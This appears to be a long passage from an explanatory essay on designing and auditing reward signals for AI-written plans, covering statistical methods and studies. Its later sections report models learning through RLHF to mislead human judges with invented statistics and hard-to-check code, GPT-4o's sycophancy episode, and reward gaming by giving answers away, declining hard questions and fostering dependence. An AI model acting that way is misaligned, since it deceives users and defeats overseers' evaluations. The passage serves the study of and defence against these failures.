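If non-experts are right 55% of the time alone and 70% with the aid, and experts are right 85% of the time, the aid closes half the gap between non-experts and experts. Detecting this improvement would take about 160 independent judgements from non-experts with the aid and another 160 from non-experts without it.

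The right answers must come from the results because experts can be wrong too, as they were in Si and colleagues' study. If experts do no better than non-experts on the test pairs, the formula is meaningless and neither group's opinion is a good target.

The developer should also score the aid without a person using it. If the critic's verdicts are right 75% of the time but people using it are right only 70% of the time, those people are rejecting good advice or adding mistakes.

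Plans with known results are scarce, but faults are easy to plant. McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one, so later reviewers had specific bugs to find. A developer could similarly take a good plan and delete the rounding step, replace a dataset with one that doesn't exist, or cut a sample to a tenth of its size. The test must also include unaltered plans, or an aid that flags every plan would get a perfect score. Planted faults differ from a model's natural mistakes, so success on them is necessary but not sufficient.

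Some trials should deliberately give judges a wrong critique. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time alone, 80% with a correct critique and 35% with a wrong one. If the critic is right 90% of the time, judges average 75.5%, so the critiques help. If the critic is right only half the time, judges average 57.5% and would do better alone.

A critique can also be judged by whether it improves the plan. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if it is relevant and the model reaches a correct answer after reading it. The critique must be relevant because the model might have fixed the answer anyway. For plans, people would be randomly assigned to carry out either the original or the revised version.

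### One plan through a rubric, a critique and a pilot

The next example is invented. A clinic has 100 appointments a week, and patients miss 20% of them. The manager wants to know whether text reminders would help, and a model proposes this experiment:

- For four weeks, text everyone with a Monday or Tuesday appointment the day before.
- Send nothing to patients with Wednesday or Thursday appointments.
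- Compare the share of missed appointments, and adopt reminders if the texted group misses fewer.

The manager and a statistician have already agreed on a rubric and on the smallest improvement worth having, a drop from 20% to 15%. The manager grades the plan.

| Criterion | Manager's verdict |
|---|---|
| Measures one clearly stated outcome | Met |
| Has a comparison group | Met |
| The groups differ only in the reminder | Met |
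| Has an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 15% | Not met |
| Staff can do it within their normal hours | Met |

The plan covers about 200 appointments per group, but the fourth criterion requires about 900. The experiment would have to run for 18 weeks.

The third verdict is wrong, for a reason given in another model's critique. People who book early in the week may differ from those who book later, so the plan should assign the texts at random. The critique also includes the objection that the plan has no comparison group. The manager checks both points against the plan and accepts only the first.

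The revised plan meets every criterion, but the experiment will fail if the texts don't arrive, and the clinic hasn't updated its phone numbers for years. The manager therefore tests this step first by sending 50 texts. Only 30 arrive, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

If reminders cut missed appointments from 20% to 15% among people who receive them, but only 60% of the group receive them, the group's rate falls only to 17%. Detecting that drop would take about 2,600 appointments per group, or a full year. The clinic should correct its phone numbers before it starts. Neither the rubric nor the critique could have revealed the problem, because the plan didn't contain the information.

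The pilot can't show whether reminders work, because 50 patients are far too few. It also makes comparisons with other plans unfair unless those plans are piloted too. A rival plan that proposed reminder letters, for example, might now look better only because nobody had checked the addresses.

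## Building the reward and checking what training does with it

A developer with thousands of votes and a few hundred outcome labels has to turn them into one score for training. It is better to use the outcome labels to measure how well the votes predict outcomes than to pool the two, because the votes so outnumber the labels that they would determine the score in almost every case.

### What students liked and what helped them learn

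Before Planorama, Balepur and others tried to merge the two kinds of evidence in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), a study of vocabulary learning. They trained a model to write mnemonics for difficult English words. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn words for a graduate admissions exam. When a student got a word wrong, the app showed one of two mnemonics for it.

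Students rated the mnemonic out of five when they saw it. After answering correctly, they voted for whichever of the two mnemonics they thought would help them learn best. The app also counted how many attempts each student needed to type the right definition. The researchers labelled the mnemonic that led to fewer attempts on average as the one that helped more.

Votes and ratings favoured the same mnemonic in 67.5% of pairs, excluding ties. Ratings matched the learning label in 50.7% of pairs, and votes matched it in 40.7%. The figure for votes comes from 59 pairs, so its confidence interval runs from about 28% to 53%, and votes may have been no worse than guessing. Students also could not tell what helped them personally. The correlation between a student's rating and the number of attempts they needed was −0.06.

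To merge the evidence, the researchers gave each mnemonic a hidden effectiveness θ between 0 and 1 and assumed that it influenced all three measures:

- Votes: each mnemonic gets a strength p, which is a logistic function of θ. A student votes for A with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B + τ), where τ sets how often students mark a tie. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 and a τ of 0.25, 48% vote for A, 32% vote for B and 20% mark a tie.
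- Ratings: θ sets the probability of each rating from one to five.
- Learning: the chance of a correct answer on each attempt is another logistic function of θ. A chance of 0.5 means two attempts on average, and a chance of 0.25 means four.

A Bayesian analysis estimates all these values together, and the mnemonic with the higher θ becomes the winner for training. This gives a label even when the vote is tied or missing, so the researchers could add 129 pairs to the 348 with a clear vote. When the resulting model was compared with one trained on votes alone, GPT-4 chose its mnemonics in 28% of comparisons and the other model's in 18%, with the rest tied.

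This is weak evidence that merging the signals improved learning. GPT-4 judged which mnemonics were better, but nobody tested whether students learnt faster with the new ones. The winning model was also trained on about a third more data.

The merged labels also stayed close to the votes. They almost always matched the vote when it was clear, so the researchers had to add noisier pairs to find enough disagreement to study. When votes and results measure different things, a single hidden quality will tend to follow whichever signal is more plentiful and consistent. The formulas also allowed the slope for learning to be negative, so a more effective mnemonic did not have to take fewer attempts.

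Votes did add information that the learning data missed. One mnemonic linked "obtuse" to "abuse" in a way that a student found insulting to people who had suffered abuse. The student who studied with it learnt the word in one attempt, so a reward based only on learning would have favoured it, but the mnemonic got the lowest possible rating and no votes.

### How many executions votes can save

Votes can also make a small number of executions go further. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's plans help more than an old model's, and has votes on 10,000 pairs but outcome labels on a random 500. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, describe a suitable method, called control variates. They use it to combine cheap verdicts from models with costly votes from people. Here votes are the cheap signal and executions the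 costly one:

estimate = average outcome in the sample − α × (average vote in the sample − average vote overall)

Suppose the new plan helped more in 52% of the sampled pairs. Voters favoured it in 63% of the sample but only 60% of all pairs, so the sample happens to contain too many pairs in which the new plan looks good. The estimate falls to 52 − 0.6 × 3, or 50.2%, if α is 0.6, but only to 51.7% if α is 0.1.

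The executed pairs determine α, which is the covariance of votes and outcomes divided by the variance of the votes. If the votes carry no information, α will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the executions. Bad votes therefore waste money but do not bias the result, apart from a usually negligible error from estimating α on the same sample.

With unlimited votes, the method reduces the number of executions needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between votes and outcomes. Each vote and each outcome counts as +1 if the new plan wins and −1 if the old one does. When each plan wins half the votes and half the outcomes, the correlation is the average product of vote and outcome. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so if they agree in a share a of the pairs, the correlation is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1.

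| Cheap signal | Agreement with outcome labels | Correlation | Executions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planorama users' majority vote | 53.8% | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Invented example | 55% | 0.10 | 1% |
| GPT-4o agent in Planorama | 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| Invented example | 80% | 0.60 | 36% |

Suppose the developer would otherwise need outcome labels on 1,000 pairs, with 15 executions per pair at $1 each. With a finite supply of 10,000 votes, 80% agreement between votes and outcomes reduces the number of pairs to 664 and saves about $5,000, while 55% agreement reduces it to 991 and saves $135. At 30 seconds per vote and $20 an hour, the votes cost about $1,700, which is less than the savings in the first case but more than the savings in the second.

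Noise in the outcome labels also limits the saving. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty et al., 2018) found the same for human ratings of text. If votes pick the truly better plan 80% of the time but only 75% of the outcome labels are right, votes and labels will agree on 65% of pairs, and the saving will drop from 36% to 9%.

A developer can improve a model judge by training it on existing outcome labels. Zhou, Song and Zanette needed up to 12.2% fewer human votes when they used an existing model judge, and up to 24.8% fewer after training the judge on earlier votes. Those judges predicted votes, which may be easier than predicting what will help.

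### Labels for single pairs

Control variates correct an average, but training a reward model requires a label for each pair. The developer can produce these labels by weighting each vote according to the voter's past accuracy.

Suppose ten people try each popcorn plan, and eight succeed with plan B and six with plan A. For simplicity, assume that one plan works for 80% of people and the other for 60%, but we don't know which is which. These results are then 7.1 times as likely if B is the better plan as if A is. Most voters chose A. If the majority picks the better plan 55% of the time on pairs with known results, its vote is evidence for A, with odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.2 to 1. Dividing 7.1 by 1.2 gives odds of 5.8 to 1 for B, or a probability of 85%.

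If majorities were right 80% of the time, the same vote would favour A by 4 to 1, and the probability for B would fall to 64%. The developer can train on these probabilities without rounding them to 0 or 1. The training loss is then lowest when the gap between the two plans' scores equals the log-odds. If majorities are right 55% of the time, B leads by 1.76, whereas training on votes alone put A ahead by 0.85.

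This gap reflects both the size of the benefit and confidence in it, so a small advantage that many trials have confirmed can produce a wider gap than a large but uncertain one. A developer who cares about the size of the benefit should instead train the model to predict each plan's success rate.

### Choosing which pairs people should try

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) recommends collecting labels where a model is unsure and relying on its predictions where it is confident. For plans, the developer would first train a model to predict outcome labels, then select each pair for labelling with a probability proportional to the model's uncertainty. The developer would divide each selected pair's correction to the prediction by that probability, so that the sample still represents all the pairs.

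Choosing by uncertainty works badly when the uncertainty scores are poor. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that the estimates can become very noisy, because extreme selection probabilities produce extreme weights. One precaution, used in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), is to mix in some uniform random sampling:

chance of selection = τ × (chance based on uncertainty) + (1 − τ) × (budget / number of pairs)

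With 10,000 pairs, a budget of 500 and a τ of 0.8, the chances work out as follows.

| Model's uncertainty about the pair | Chance based on uncertainty | Chance after mixing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 10% | 9% | 11 |
| A tenth of the average | 0.5% | 1.4% | 71 |

Without mixing, the second pair would have a weight of 200, and one confident but wrong prediction could shift the overall estimate by two percentage points. Mixing reduces the possible shift to 0.7 points.

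Plans need this precaution because the six reward models in Planorama agreed on most pairs but were poor at predicting which plans helped, so their agreement would have been a bad reason to skip a pair. The developer can also divide the pairs into groups, for example by subject and difference in length, and sample from each. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) found that this kind of sampling added to the gains from control variates.

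### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Training will push the model to exploit any errors left in the reward, however carefully the developer combines the evidence. Wen and colleagues, who distinguished the true, human and training rewards, measured how this affects human judges.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote programs. In a pilot study, judges mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

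People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
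| False approvals | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training, but judges accepted more wrong answers as right. The rate of these false approvals rose by about 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs. Wen and colleagues counted them only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which problems it failed.

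Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setup, so a few gullible judges did not cause the overall increase. Judges also spent at least as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones. The later answers contained invented statistics that people found persuasive, and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The later programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote despite being wrong.

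Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled judges far less often, but their arguments were less convincing because the reward did not depend on the explanations.

### What the 2026 review found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review published on ICLR Blogposts. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

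The reason was in the code, which cut every story off after about 480 tokens. When the reviewers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument they were scoring. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward didn't measure whether it had, so training could teach it little except persuasive writing.

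Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups, the questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they brought back the shortened stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy hardly rose above guessing. However, accuracy did not fall as the training reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the original pattern.

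The review did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the 28% of answers that were still wrong. It also did not rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task. The programming code had a milder fault than hiding most of the story. It cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

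Wen's team defends the setup as realistic. They withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long document either. They also argue that cutting long inputs is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The first point is reasonable, since a judge who has only read a plan also lacks the facts needed to assess it. The second is less convincing, because a developer who wants correct answers would avoid training on questions that the model cannot answer. The original paper mentioned neither limitation, though both affect how readers should interpret it.

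The finding that people approved more wrong answers from these models after training still holds. But the size of the increase is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF, and the reviewers' rerun suggests that a model can learn to answer correctly when it has the facts and the reward depends on them. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

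A reward model for plans has a similar gap unless its training data include outcome labels.

### User feedback in a real product

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

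OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the user data. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

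This is OpenAI's own account and gives no figures. The update combined several changes, including one to the model's memory of past conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The failure of the user trial is easier to interpret, because the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward.

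In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when users later recognise a bad result, but many never do. OpenAI also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### How a model can game an outcome reward

Training on results removes the reward for merely looking helpful, but a model can also exploit the way a developer measures results. In the programming task in Wen and colleagues' study, the training reward depended on running each program on two simple tests, not on anyone's opinion. Two tests were too few, and the model learnt to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Correctness improved when the reward required a program to pass every test (34 per problem on average).

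The easiest way to exploit a reward for plans is to give the answer away. A plan that said "The answer is 82. Type 82." would work for almost everyone on the popcorn question. If the model's own answers are right 70% of the time, such plans succeed 70% of the time, and plan B is still better at 80%. Once the model is right 95% of the time, giving the answer away gets more reward. This is fine for a user who only wants the answer, but a product meant to teach, or to keep a person checking the work, needs a rule against it. Planorama had such a rule. In training, software should also enforce it by rejecting any plan that contains a final or intermediate answer.

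A model may also learn to favour easy questions. Suppose 100 users each ask one question, and the success rate is 95% on the 50 easy questions and 55% on the 50 hard ones, so 75 users succeed. If the model learns to decline half of the hard questions, the success rate on the questions it answers rises to about 82%, but only about 61 users succeed. The developer should count declined questions as failures and compare plans only with other plans for the same question. This also stops a model from replacing a hard task with a simpler one without telling the user.

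Rewarding success with the plan can also make users dependent on plans. Suppose 80% of users succeed with plan B and 50% then solve a similar question alone, while a plan that dictates every keystroke leads to 90% and 30%. If w is the value of unaided success relative to success with the plan, plan B earns more when

0.8 + 0.5w > 0.9 + 0.3w

which is true when w is above 0.5. The developer has to choose w, ideally with the people who use the product. A random sample of users is enough to check that later unaided performance is not falling. Counting return visits as a success would make dependence worse, because people also come back when they cannot manage alone.

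Some tricks will be hard to predict. Human reviewers should therefore read the plans whose scores rise fastest during training, and users should be able to report a plan as offensive or unsafe whatever its success rate.

### The objection that this is paternalistic

If people prefer plan A but plan B helps them more, a developer who trains the model to write plan B overrides their choice. People may have good reasons to prefer plan A, such as saving time or not caring much about the answer. Balepur and colleagues themselves warn that optimising only for helpfulness risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect.

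The developer can let users' preferences set a plan's goal and style, and use results to judge how well the plan serves that goal. A plan for a user who wants a quick estimate should be judged mainly on time, and a plan for one who wants to learn should be judged on the user's later unaided work. Users' votes can decide wording, length and tone among plans that work about equally well, for example those with success rates within two points of the best.

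This doesn't settle cases like popcorn, where users ask for the right answer and still choose plan A. The developer can tell these users that plan A takes 40 seconds and works for 60 people in 100, while plan B takes 70 seconds and works for 80. Someone who chooses A after reading this has made an informed choice, and the developer should respect it in the product. The developer learns much less about what someone values from their vote if they expected both plans to work.

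The objection is stronger when the developer's measure of success is a guess. For a plan for a week of family meals, the developer might count the meals cooked, while the family cares more about eating together. Users should help define success in such tasks, and if they dislike a plan that scores well, the measure may be wrong. A school or an employer may also set goals that the user would not choose. It should tell users what those goals are, because otherwise a student who wants the answer will think a hint is a bad reply.

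### An audit before release

The developer can check whether training has helped users with a new trial, on questions that played no part in training:

1. Save the model before training and at regular points during it, and have each version write a plan for every question.
2. Randomly assign people to carry out a plan from one of the versions or to answer with no plan.
3. Ask other people, who have only read a plan, whether it would lead most users to the right answer.
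4. Have experts identify plans that give a wrong answer even when someone follows them exactly, and count how often judges approve these.

The fourth step should compare the two versions only on questions where both wrote a wrong plan, as Wen and colleagues did. This will miss plans like popcorn plan A, whose steps are all correct, but comparing approval with success will reveal them.

The next table shows invented results from one such trial. Without a plan, 55% of people succeed.

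| Version | Judges who approve | Users who succeed | False approvals of wrong plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| After 100 steps | 77% | 76% | 41% |
| After 200 steps | 83% | 77% | 50% |
| After 300 steps | 89% | 72% | 63% |

Approval and success both rise at first, but then success falls back while approval keeps rising. After 300 steps, approval is at its highest, but users do hardly better than they did with plans from before training. Even so, their success rate is 17 points higher than that of the group without a plan. Comparing against that group becomes more important over time, because people may get better at the task or start using other tools, which could raise success in a later trial even if the plans haven't improved.

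With 2,000 executions per group, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is just under 3 points, so the developer can be confident of the rise from 70% to 76% and the fall from 77% to 72%, but not of the change from 76% to 77%. The five groups need 10,000 executions, which cost $10,000 at a dollar each. Testing every version in a single trial also avoids differences between groups recruited at different times.

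The developer should write down a stopping rule before seeing any results. One rule is to accept a later version only if users succeed detectably more often with its plans and judges do not approve detectably more of its wrong plans. In this example, the version after 100 steps passes and the version after 200 steps does not, so the developer releases the 100-step version. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a lucky result, so with three comparisons a 99% confidence interval is safer than a 95% one. The 6-point rise still passes at 99%.

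If something seems wrong, expert testers should also be able to delay a release until people have tried a sample of the plans that worried them. An automatic detector is not a safe substitute. Wen and colleagues tried one that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

If a version fails the audit, the developer should have people carry out the plans whose scores rose most during training, since the reward probably overrates some of them. Those results can become outcome labels for the next round of training, but the next audit then needs new questions.
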